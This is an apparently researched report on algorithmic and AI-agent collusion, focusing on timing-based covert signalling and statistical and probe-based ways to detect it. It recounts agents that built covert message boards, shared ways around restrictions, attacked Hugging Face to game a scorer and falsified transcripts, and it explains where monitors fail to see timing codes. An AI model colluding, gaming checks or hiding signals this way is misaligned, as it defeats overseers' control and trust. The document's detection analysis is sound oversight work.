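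In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), two pricing algorithms took turns setting prices, each choosing while its rival's price stayed fixed. With a small set of possible prices, they could learn to settle on a collusive price. As the set grew, they more often ended up in uneven price cycles, with prices still above the competitive level.

When sellers move together, each has to predict the other's next price, and one that undercuts has a full round before anyone can respond. When they take turns, each knows the price it is competing with, but its rival can respond before it can change its own price again. A seller can also raise its price and see whether the other follows, though it loses some sales by doing so. BP did much the same with its Wednesday rises. Fuelwatch made everyone submit prices simultaneously, so BP created an order of moves by acting a day before the others,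 whereas Klein imposed one on the simulated sellers. Sellers could not choose when to move in either simulation, so the timing of their moves carried no message.

Critics question how much these simulations reveal about real sellers. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective, and that competitors in such studies are committed to using the same algorithm. Sharing an algorithm may be a common cause of their high prices. Siegieda's *Convergence to Multiple Price Equilibria in Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) used Klein's set-up to show that average prices combine a variety of prices and cycles. An average above the competitive level therefore does not show that the sellers learned one common strategy.

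*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found that colluding algorithms can produce prices that rise and fall with demand, a pattern that might seem innocent. Undercutting is most tempting in a boom, when there are more sales to win, and Q-learning sellers that could observe demand learned to adjust their prices as theories of collusion predict. A regulator therefore cannot rule out collusion merely because prices follow demand.

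Unlike Q-learning, language models do not start from nothing. They were trained on text about price wars and price leadership, so the objection about slow learning probably applies less to them. Yet experiments on language-model agents give mixed results. The bidders in *Beyond the Transcript* coordinated, but through a link between their models that rival companies' agents would not normally have, and repeated play did not make Buscemi and colleagues' agents more cooperative. Neither study tested whether agents could coordinate through the timing of price changes. An agent could raise prices in the way Brown and MacKay describe without being able to do this, as long as it reacted faster than its rival and kept to its rule.

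### When does parallel pricing become an agreement?

US law prohibits agreements to fix prices, but not high prices as such. The simplest case in *Communication among Competitors* (Carlton, Gertner and Rosenfield, 1997) is one where competitors meet, agree on what each will do and then do it. The case is harder if the firms' prices merely depend on each other and the only communication is public, such as a prediction about the industry. A court may then have to work out what the firms would have charged without the communication.

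Economists usually define collusion by its results, as Dou and colleagues did. The standard definition, as given by Byrne and de Roos, also requires that the threat of punishment sustain the extra profits, but how the firms began to collude does not matter. The law instead focuses on communication, mainly in words.

The Justice Department made two charges in the airline case. The first was that the airlines had negotiated price-fixing agreements through ATP, which are illegal in themselves. The second was that they had agreed to run ATP in a way that made coordination unnecessarily easy. The second charge did not require proof that the airlines had agreed on any particular fare, but the court would have had to weigh the system's effects on competition.

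Either theory would be hard to apply to Perth, because the sellers had no shared system of their own and the state published their prices. A prosecutor without evidence of phone calls would have to show that BP's price changes were themselves messages. Byrne and de Roos interpret them that way, but also call the legal definition of collusion highly ambiguous.

The sellers in Brown and MacKay's model make no agreement. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that a policy debate focused on collusion misses such cases, since a single firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices even in a competitive market. Powers like the CMA's, which can address harmful coordination without proof of an understanding, suit these cases better.

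Regulators were still working out their approach in 2025. Canada's Competition Bureau held a consultation that August, and one submission, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2025), said pricing algorithms make markets more efficient but warned of tacit collusion (coordination without an explicit agreement). Fisher (2025) was more critical, arguing that any price cuts from these algorithms soon give way to higher prices. Musolff's results support this where sellers adopt resetting strategies, but price cycles are rare, so it may not happen everywhere.

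The council's two suppliers would be in a similar legal position to the petrol sellers if their agents had learned from experience what a Monday bid meant. B could say that it had only reacted sensibly to a public arrival time. To prove more than parallel conduct, the council would need evidence that A chose Monday as a signal to B, or that the suppliers had given their agents a shared code.

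## Have deployed AI agents coordinated this way?

The closest real cases so far are two incidents in 2026 in which large groups of AI agents used readable text to coordinate without permission. The agents apparently all belonged to OpenAI, which was training or testing them, so they were not yet working for customers.

### Answers on a disused wiki

Collusion Wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (4 September 2026) describes the first incident. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the activity was on a 25-year-old German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) also attributes the posts to OpenAI's agents.

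The agents had to look up facts on the web within a time limit. A task usually had five questions. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then a break of more than 43 minutes, but a follow-up question could allow as little as 65 seconds. The agents were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but they found a way to post and used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. An agent with about a minute to answer gained a lot if another had already posted what it needed.

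The first post on the German wiki appeared on 24 May. On 16 June, activity jumped and the agents began to message each other directly. OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents almost stopped posting the next day. Collusion Wiki concludes that OpenAI had probably found the board and intervened.

The agents coordinated in words and needed no secret code. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) classified 31.6% of the wiki revisions as messages between agents, based on their wording. The agents also put timing information into words, as in one quoted post stating that the timer for the third question runs for 15 minutes.

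On 19 June, one agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages alphabetically, and used this to keep a backup page online for longer. The order of the deletions was only a side channel, but an agent receiving covert messages through the order of another agent's actions would also need to notice such patterns.

### A message board inside OpenAI

The second incident ended in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its team spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning.

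The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in training used this service on 12 May to leave a note asking for a file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. In early July, the agents used the service so heavily that they caused an outage. OpenAI replaced the service on 6 July, which erased the messages, and resumed testing the next day. By 8 July, the agents had built a new message board in the replacement.

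About 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through one specified weakness. Many had concluded that their task was impossible, so they looked for a way to trick the scoring program into passing them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

The board was a covert storage channel built on a service not meant to carry messages. The messages were in heavily abbreviated English. On finding the board, one agent called it "a covert mailbox among agents".

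The board grew out of a side channel. The package service let agents see what others were installing, which revealed that other agents were running at the same time, before any of them tried to communicate. OpenAI found a similar pattern in training. An agent would write a note as a memory aid or to test a system, and another agent that found the note would infer that other agents were present. This resembles ritualisation, but these agents could write to each other in English, so they never had to work out what an action meant.

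### Heartbeats, deadlines and silence

A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the messages stop, observers know roughly when the program stopped. On the wiki, the agents set up heartbeats to find out when OpenAI's systems would shut them down. On the Hugging Face board, they wanted to know when the isolated computing environments they worked in would be reset. An agent called NEWSIG built an automatic log for this purpose, and the time its heartbeat stopped showed when a reset had happened.

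The end of a heartbeat resembles a timing code because its timing conveys information, but the reset determined that timing, not an agent's choice, and NEWSIG had openly labelled the log as a record of resets. In a timing code, a sender would vary the intervals to convey something it knew, such as whether to go ahead with a plan, which a heartbeat with fixed intervals cannot do.

Agents used silence more deliberately when they announced a plan and a deadline, then went ahead if nobody objected. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and the agent in charge of it did not respond. Another agent announced a countdown, received no objection and put its own copy in place. The agent in charge later thanked it. Silence worked as a one-bit signal only because the agent had announced what silence would mean.

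Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and took the lack of a reply as permission. The agents in *SentinelBench* had a median reaction time of more than 40 seconds. At that speed, an agent that watched the board constantly would have missed the deadline more than half the time, and one busy with its own task would almost always have missed it. The lack of a reply was therefore weak evidence that no one objected.

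Agents also saw timing patterns that did not exist. Resets came in waves, and agents repeatedly predicted the next one from very few cases. One agent noticed a similar interval between two large waves and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no wave came when it expected. Agents that look for timing patterns without prompting might notice a real signal or act on a false one.

The largest coincidence in the log came at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process killed them, so they probably did not stop in response to a signal.

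### What the investigators could have missed

METR's and OpenAI's reports of 26 August 2026 describe no case in which agents passed information through a timing or ordering code. Collusion Wiki's report of 4 September lists none among its findings either.

This is only moderate evidence that no such code existed, because these investigations were not designed to find one. METR sorted the messages by their wording. Its transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the team estimated the times and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls. The team also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and sometimes didn't notice their mistakes until later.

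The agents' reasoning is better evidence. They wrote openly in it about cheating and falsifying their records, so agents that planned a timing code would probably have written about that too. Von Arx and colleagues could not check the reasoning behind the wiki posts, because they saw only the posts.

### Would agents accept a secret channel?

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would accept a secret advantage over other players. Four agents played either the bluffing card game Liar's Bar or Cleanup, in which players compete for apples that stop growing if the river gets too polluted. The researchers offered one agent a tool, either a private message channel or a private strategic hint, to share with a partner of its choice. The standard offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. The agent could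 refuse without a penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. The researchers also repeated the offers without telling the agents to maximise their survival and points, and offered fair tools open to every player. The table below shows how often four of the models accepted.

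| Offer | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret channel | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret channel, no instruction to maximise | 100% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret hint | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret hint, no instruction to maximise | 14% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Fair analysis tool | 100% | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| Fair guidance tool | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |

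Refusals depended on the wording. When the offer described the same secret tools neutrally, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hint 49%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer but accepted the neutral one.

Models may have accepted the unfair tools for reasons other than a wish to collude. The ten that did so also accepted the fair tools at least 95% of the time, so some may accept almost any tool. Claude's refusals are just as hard to interpret, because it refused the fair tools too. The clearest evidence about motive comes from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which were much less willing to accept the hint when they weren't told to maximise their results.

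Coordination also requires a willing partner. GPT-4.1 picked Claude as its partner for 97% of the hints it accepted, and Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. In full games with four small open-weight models, pairs that obtained a tool coordinated against the other players and gained a lasting lead in points. But the researchers had supplied a text channel, so no pair had to invent a code.

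### How cheating spread

In the Hugging Face incident, unauthorised behaviour spread quickly once agents could communicate. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read files on the company's servers. Participation then quickly rose above 90%.

METR's analysis agents classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in the scoring program, 25 had received an assignment from another agent and 21 wanted to help their peers. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

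The agents' reasoning shows that the messages influenced what they did. For example, after seeing a post that confirmed the breach, one agent dropped its earlier project and created a place on the board to organise the attack. The agents might have behaved alike even without messages, though, since about 95% of them ran on the same model and many had impossible tasks.

### How likely is a timing code?

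In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that more capable agents will increasingly create their own communication systems. He worries that these will help agents form groups and develop goals their developers did not intend. Whether agents would ever use timing to communicate depends partly on how much information they need to convey.

The Hugging Face board carried thousands of files and tens of thousands of messages. Liang and colleagues' agents conveyed about 0.7 bits a minute through delays on a web page. At that rate, a 100-character message in capitals, digits and underscores would take about 12 hours, so timing could not have replaced the board. But some of the board's most important messages amounted to a choice between GO and HOLD. That choice is one bit, which would take about a minute and a half to send. A timing signal could therefore trigger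 a joint action that agents had already planned by other means.

Sceptics can reply that agents usually have easier ways to communicate. When OpenAI erased the first board, the agents set up another in readable text within about two days. In expertium's thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that if developers keep closing such channels, agents might eventually find it easier to disguise their messages than to set up another board. The commenter was especially worried about automatic monitors that check the reasoning in every training run, because they detect far more attempts than people do. The commenter was discussing steganography and granted that there are reasons not to worry much about it yet, but the argument applies equally to timing, which leaves nothing unusual in the text.

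The agents' treatment of their own transcripts offers some support for this concern. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that agents had made as tests. Some agents thus tried to conceal what they had done because they expected a check. However, they did not try to disguise their reasoning, and they continued to post readable messages, so nothing suggests that they were moving towards coordinating through timing.

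Agents would also have to establish a timing code before they could use it, and even conventions that agents could explain in words took time to catch on. The first agent to create a personal mailbox on the board announced it publicly, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea and posted instructions, and its mailbox received the first message from another agent roughly five hours after that. Agents that could not write to each other would have no way to give such instructions.

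Even a short period of open communication might be enough for agents to agree on a timing code. On 13 July, an agent proposed a way to sign messages cryptographically so that others could not impersonate it, and at least 19 agents had posted their keys by the end of the day. Agents that can agree on a signature scheme could probably also agree on what an early or late action means, and could then use that code without the board.

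Noise is a serious problem for fast codes but matters much less when the code is slow, since even an agent that keeps time badly could presumably use a calendar to tell Monday from Friday. The Hugging Face agents had the further problem that resets returned their memory to an earlier state. An agent that forgot when its partner had last acted could not measure the gap before the next action.

Finally, agents need a reason to coordinate. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely as any other to be discussed. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Most of them seem to have turned to each other when they could not succeed alone.

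METR noticed no free-riding among the agents once they were on the board, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But these agents worked for one company, mostly ran on one model and did not compete with each other. Agents that work for rivals may help each other less.

AI agents will have more opportunities to meet as they come to share markets and websites. METR mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites where agents had gathered. Agents that can signal to each other on a shared site may still lack a common interest.

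The two road suppliers' agents have a common interest in avoiding competition. They have no message board and need to communicate only one bit per contract. These conditions make a timing code more plausible than it was in either incident, where agents had no limit on how much they could write.

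## How can coordination be detected from action logs?

An auditor can check whether one agent's timing is unusual, or whether two agents' actions match more often than they would by chance. Either test can reveal a pattern worth investigating, but to find its cause, the auditor usually has to change something and see whether the pattern changes too.

### Gaps that are too regular

The oldest tests examine the time gaps between one sender's packets. Cabuk and colleagues designed a channel that sent a packet for a 1 and nothing for a 0, along with two ways to detect it. Both rely on every gap in such a channel being roughly a multiple of the same interval.

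Their regularity test divides 2,000 packets into windows of, say, 100 and calculates the standard deviation σ of the gaps in each window. For every pair of windows i and j, it then calculates

|σᵢ − σⱼ| / σᵢ.

The score is the standard deviation of all these values. A low score means the gaps vary by about the same amount throughout. The covert channel scored 4.6, compared with 16.5 for file transfers and 34.3 for web traffic.

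The second test sorts the gaps by length and counts how many neighbouring gaps in the sorted list are almost equal. In the covert channel, 40% of neighbouring gaps differed by less than 0.5%, compared with 8% to 11% in ordinary traffic.

In 2004, both tests detected every example of the simplest channel. The regularity test raised no false alarms, while the second test usually flagged one ordinary sample in ten. But the regularity test failed when the sender used several intervals, and the second test missed most channels when half the traffic was ordinary.

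Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, found a more basic problem with the regularity test, which is that its scores vary widely even for ordinary web traffic (mean 12.6, standard deviation 23.0). A single window of nearly equal gaps makes the σᵢ in the denominator very small and the score very large. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms, the test detected only 49% of samples from the simplest channel.

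Gianvecchio and Wang proposed two entropy tests instead. One sorts the lengths of the gaps into 65,536 bins, chosen so that ordinary traffic would fill them equally. A channel that alters the lengths fills the bins unevenly, which lowers the entropy.

The other test examines the order of the gaps. It uses only five bins and measures how uncertain the next gap is when the previous ones are known:

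H(X₁, …, Xₘ) − H(X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁).

In a short log, most long patterns occur only once, so whatever followed them looks perfectly predictable. The test corrects for this by adding the entropy of a single gap, multiplied by the share of patterns that occur only once. It repeats the calculation for several pattern lengths m and keeps the lowest result.

Ordinary web traffic scored 1.96 bits on this test, out of a possible 2.32. A covert channel that replayed time gaps from real traffic in a new order scored 2.22. Its gaps had normal lengths, but the hidden message determined their order, so the sequence lacked the patterns of real traffic.

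The table shows how many covert samples each test caught at a 1% false alarm rate. The third channel used a device that delayed a typist's keystrokes by up to 20 milliseconds.

| Test | Packets at set intervals | Real gaps in a new order | Slightly delayed keystrokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy of gap lengths | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Corrected entropy of gap order | 100% | 100% | 4% |

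Both entropy tests are needed, because each misses a channel that the other catches. They also require a lot of data. Gianvecchio and Wang used 2,000 packets per sample, and another 10 million to learn what ordinary traffic looks like. A supplier's agent that makes twenty bids a year will never produce a log that long, but an agent that makes thousands of tool calls a day might.

The auditor also needs to know how ordinary agents time their actions. *Form Without Function* (2026) measured the gaps between actions for the 100 most active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. For 99 of them, the standard deviation of the gaps was at least 70% of the average gap, which the study classed as irregular. An auditor who assumed that automated agents act at regular intervals would therefore have the wrong baseline.

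### Does one agent's timing predict another's choice?

Gap tests cannot catch agent A if its bidding days look normal. The council can compare them with agent B's prices instead. Suppose the log covers 20 contracts:

| | B bids high | B bids low |
|---|---|---|
| A bids on Monday | 8 | 2 |
| A bids on Friday | 2 | 8 |

Knowing which days A bid reduces the uncertainty about whether B bid high from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. But in a sample this small, even unrelated agents would usually show some mutual information.

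A permutation test shows how much mutual information to expect by chance. The auditor leaves A's days as they are, shuffles B's prices among the 20 contracts and recalculates it, then repeats this many times. About 2.3% of shuffles produce 0.28 bits or more. This share is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the two agents were unrelated.

B set its prices after A had bid, so the prices cannot have caused A's timing, but something else may have caused both. Suppose ten of the contracts are in the north, near the depot of A's supplier. A bid on Monday for nine of these and B bid high for nine, with eight in common. In the south, A bid on Monday for one contract and B bid high for a different one.

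These numbers add up to the table above. If the auditor shuffles B's prices only among contracts in the same area, every shuffle produces at least as many matches as the real log. So once the area is known, A's timing gives no further information about B's prices. A permutation test is reliable only if its shuffle preserves every innocent link between the agents.

If agents act often, an auditor can also compare the times at which they are busy. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, did this for customers who copy an AI model by collecting its answers through many accounts. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts. Each account is busy 20% of the time, seemingly at random, but there are never more than eight busy at once. Khilar's occupancy ratio measures this turn-taking:

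R = variance of the number of busy accounts / sum of the variances of the individual accounts.

Each account has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the variances of all 40 add up to 6.4. If the accounts were independent, the number of busy accounts would also have a variance of 6.4, and R would be 1. If the eight programs never pause, exactly eight accounts are busy at any moment, so the count doesn't vary and R is 0. If accounts tend to be busy at the same moments, R is above 1.

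Khilar tested the method on groups whose membership was known, using 742 accounts on a live system and up to 3,069 real accounts in records from a commercial service. Given 20% of a group's accounts, which another alarm might have identified, the method used timing to rank the remaining accounts within 20 minutes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen group member scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent account, so guessing gives 0.5. The method's AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 for several kinds of group.

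The method also found two real groups in those records, with 46 and 56 accounts. However, it failed to find the rotating groups that Khilar had added to the records when it had no list of suspects to start from. Khilar writes that timing shows that accounts share machinery but not why they share it, and a company that legitimately spreads its work over several accounts looks exactly like a group of copiers.

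### How every pair came from different agents

Murtuza's October 2026 analysis of the wiki on which OpenAI's agents had swapped answers shows how a permutation test can go wrong. Murtuza tested whether different agents tended to edit the same page at around the same time. The program listed pairs of edits to the same page, counted those by two different agents, and compared that count with the counts from 2,000 shuffles of the agents' names.

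In the first run, the program discarded all pairs from a single agent before the test began, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents. The p-value of about 0.0005 looked like strong evidence of coordination, but it was a result of this filtering.

An example with three edits shows the error. Agent A makes edits 1 and 2, and agent B makes edit 3. The program discards the pair 1–2 because both edits are by the same agent, and keeps 1–3 and 2–3. If a shuffle then moves B's name to edit 1, the pair 2–3 belongs to A alone and the count falls from two to one, because the pair 1–2 stays discarded even though its edits now have different agents. A shuffle can therefore lower the count but never raise it. The p-value of 1/2,001 was the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can produce, and almost any busy log would have produced it. Murtuza discovered the error because the two totals were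 identical.

The corrected program listed every pair of edits made within 24 hours of each other, regardless of who made them. It covered 606 agents with at least five edits each and excluded eight general pages, such as the welcome page. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) were by two different agents.

If all 606 agents had edited equally often, about 99.8% of pairs would have come from different agents by chance. The observed share was significantly lower than in the shuffled logs (p ≈ 0.001), so the edits clustered within agents, not between them. Murtuza attributes this to single agents building long pages of links in one session. The result had the same direction whether the analysis required at least one, three, five or ten edits per agent.

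The eight general pages would have distorted the result because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of edits. Including them increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the share of pairs from different agents to 95%. Almost every agent that visits a wiki may edit its welcome page, whether or not it is coordinating with anyone.

The corrected result is consistent with the coordination visible in the text. The agents sent each other answers, and 53 agents restored pages that the moderator had deleted. The test measured only who edited near whom. An agent that edits a page ten times in a day creates 45 pairs by itself, while a single reply from another agent adds only ten more. The test also had little power to detect clustering between agents, since the share expected by chance was close to 100%.

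It also could not have detected a timing code, because it treated gaps of one minute and 20 hours alike and did not check whether the length of a gap predicted what another agent did next.

The results of a text search depend on the search terms. Murtuza first searched for words such as "message" and "reply" and found only 33 messages between agents. After reading samples of the posts, Murtuza searched for the agents' own vocabulary, such as "relay" and "cohort", and found 4,320.

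Simple data errors also hid evidence. Two files used different names for the same pages, so at first none of the 5,217 recorded deletions matched a page. Correcting the names matched 3,969 of them. In a test file, a standard routine for reading dates silently dropped three of 903 valid times. Lost times are especially harmful to timing tests because a single missing action turns two short gaps into a long one.

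After matching the deletions, Murtuza found that pages had on average 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before. Murtuza took this highly significant difference to mean that deletions discouraged editing. But a moderator is most likely to delete pages that agents have just edited, so some decline would be likely even if deletions had no effect.

### Accounts that post together

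Researchers who study propaganda on social media have long looked for accounts that act at nearly the same time. One method tested in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) uses five-minute windows. If one account shares a hashtag twice and another shares it three times within a window, the link between them gains two points. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) uses 30-minute intervals and notes that accounts in one campaign may also act at different times.

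In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) examine pairs of accounts. Whenever one account acts on an item, such as a link or a hashtag, they measure how long the other takes to act on it next, so they don't have to choose a time window. They compare the average delay with the averages from 100 versions of the log in which the times are random. The result depends on what those versions preserve from the original log, so they tried four kinds.

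| What the random versions preserve | What can still look like coordination |
|---|---|
| The overall period of activity | Similar daily rhythms, reactions to the same item |
| Each account's own active period | Similar daily rhythms, reactions to the same item |
| Each account's dates and usual hours | Reactions to the same item |
| The times at which all accounts acted on the item | Similar daily rhythms |

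The last kind prevents false alarms when many people share a popular post at once. It could also hide a real campaign, because if the campaign's accounts produced most of the activity on an item, most of the random times would come from the campaign.

Iannucci and colleagues applied the method to 26 known information operations and seven kinds of action, such as reposting and replying. Their results agreed with the known labels better than earlier published results did, although the evaluations were not exactly comparable. For most kinds of action, the choice of random versions changed how detectable an operation appeared.

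They also found that search programs almost always returned a group of accounts with significantly dense links, even when that group was not the operation. Dense links alone are therefore not enough to confirm an operation.

Combining different kinds of evidence makes weaker signals detectable. Iannucci and colleagues calculated that with M independent kinds of evidence of equal strength, the signal needed in each falls by a factor of √M, so four kinds halve it. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) combines reposts, hashtags and links, and suggests that timestamps could be added. It considers only accounts with at least ten relevant posts.

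*MoltGraph* (2026) studied AI agents on Moltbook and found that coordinated episodes were usually short, many lasting less than a day, and that a few agents accounted for much of the activity. It recommends treating such episodes as warnings for people to investigate, not as proof of intent.

### Half a million pairs

The council's two bidders form one pair, but 1,000 agents on a website form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. A test that wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent pairs would raise about 500 false alarms. If five pairs were coordinating and the test caught them all, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

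The auditor could demand stronger evidence. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, each pair would need a p-value of about one in ten million. If A's days and B's prices are each split evenly, reaching that level takes 24 matching contracts in a row, more than the council awards in a year. A permutation test would need about ten million shuffles per pair, because 2,000 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 0.0005.

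Testing fewer pairs is usually better. The council can limit its comparisons to suppliers that bid for the same contracts, and a website can start with a few known offenders, as Khilar did. Testing for whole groups also helps if the groups are large. Under Iannucci and colleagues' formula for an exhaustive search, detecting ten coordinated accounts among 1,000 requires a signal about three times as strong as detecting fifty.

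Repeated checks create the same problem as many pairs. An auditor who tests the bidders after every contract will eventually see a low p-value by chance. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe a standard remedy. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each contract, the auditor multiplies it by

P(observation if the agents coordinate) / P(observation if they do not).

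Suppose A's day would match B's price 75% of the time with coordination and 50% without. The auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplying it by 1.5 after each match and by 0.5 after each mismatch, so twelve matches in a row from the start would take it past 100. If the agents are not coordinating, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the auditor checks. This method generally needs more data than a single test planned in advance.

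### Schedules, outages and identical models

A pattern too strong to be chance can still have an innocent cause, such as two agents both starting work on the hour. Some of Khilar's tests estimate what chance would produce by shifting each account's timeline by a separate random amount. This preserves each account's rhythm but breaks any shared schedule, so two accounts that only share a schedule may seem linked.

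An outage can have a similar effect, because all the agents on a site stop and resume together. Khilar removes site-wide changes before comparing particular accounts. Identical models are harder to allow for, because two copies may react to the same news after the same delay, and the log would not show that they share a design.

Experiments can separate these causes. Khilar designed one in which the provider of an AI model flips a secret coin for each request and, on heads, delays the end of the answer by a fraction of a second. If the program that receives the answer sends its next request from another account, that request will also be late, but only after heads. A shared schedule, an outage or an identical model cannot make the other account's delays match the secret coin flips. The test therefore shows that one program uses both accounts, but not whether it does so for a bad reason.

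The council could run a similar experiment by hiding the arrival times for ten of 20 contracts, chosen at random. Suppose B's prices match A's days for all ten contracts with visible times but only five of the ten with hidden times. If hiding the times made no difference, a random choice would produce such a clear split only 1.6% of the time. That would be good evidence that B was reading the arrival times and not just the road survey. The council could also tell A beforehand which times it would hide, to test whether A bids early in order to be seen.

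Whoever runs the agents can also run comparisons in which copies do the same tasks without seeing each other's actions. If the copies' actions still match, their design and the task are enough to explain the pattern. Rose and colleagues' stricter definition of collusion needs these comparisons, because it requires that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without the communication. They used a weaker definition based on correlation, since a monitor cannot always run such comparisons. To run them, the council would need the suppliers' cooperation, or a regulator with the power to demand it.

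### A proposed detector for agents

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes combining several of these tests in one detector. In one example, very similar to the road contracts, rival suppliers' agents use the phrasing, timing or order of their actions to agree on who will win each round, and the platform's operator sees only well-formed bids.

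The detector would calculate five kinds of evidence:

- the mutual information between an agent's visible behaviour and an outcome, such as who wins
- how far the log differs from versions with shuffled agent identities, in standard deviations
- how far the agents' wording differs from normal wording
- the entropy and regularity of the gaps between actions
- the patterns in the agents' tool calls

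A detector trained on known examples would combine these into a single score. It would then score control runs in which no agents collude, and set its threshold so that only 1% or 0.1% of those runs exceed it. A 0.1% threshold needs about 1,000 control runs, because fewer would provide too little data on such rare scores.

Nobody yet knows how well the detector would work. The August 2026 paper contains tables of detection rates, but Ghanem labels all the values as illustrative placeholders to be replaced by real measurements, so they are not evidence for or against the detector.

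The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the control runs resemble real conditions. For example, if no supplier in the control runs had a depot that gave it early cost estimates, the detector might flag an honest supplier that had one.

### Looking inside the models

Besides the log, a developer can examine a language model's activations, the large sets of numbers it calculates as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a particular pattern in activations. Rose and colleagues created NARCBench, a set of tests for probes that detect collusion. They trained probes on simulated committee meetings in which some agents had instructions to collude, combined the probes' scores for all the agents in a group, and tested the method on other tasks.

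In one task, a blackjack game, an agent counted cards and used a code in ordinary table talk to tell its teammate when to raise its bets. The best detection method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for each of four open-weight models. Monitors that read only the conversation did much worse. Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games, even with examples of collusion from the probes' training data. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not, when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

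The probes were less reliable when agents had colluded without being told to. Probes would be most useful in these cases, because agents mentioned their coordination in only two of the 229 collusive episodes in one set.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) suspected that the probes were detecting the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do it. They added agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it. The NARCBench probe could not distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's best probe had an AUROC of 1.00, which fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

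The activations contained some information about the decision. When agents with the same instructions were free to choose, a probe trained on their choices distinguished agents that joined from agents that refused with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was removed. It was still a weak alarm, catching 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Another probe reached an AUROC of 0.995 on models trained to have a collusive goal. Mohsin and Rahman also found that probes raised more false alarms than intended when the prompts were worded differently.

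Tests on action logs need the same kind of control that the refusing agents provide. A detector that can distinguish a signalling supplier from one that bids on random days may still fail to distinguish it from a supplier whose estimates are ready early.

Neither study tested timing. The blackjack players took turns and signalled in words, and Mohsin and Rahman's agents spoke in a fixed order over four rounds. Using a probe does not require knowing how agents send their signals, so a probe might detect that an agent is waiting in order to signal. There would be less for it to detect in an agent that bid early only out of habit.

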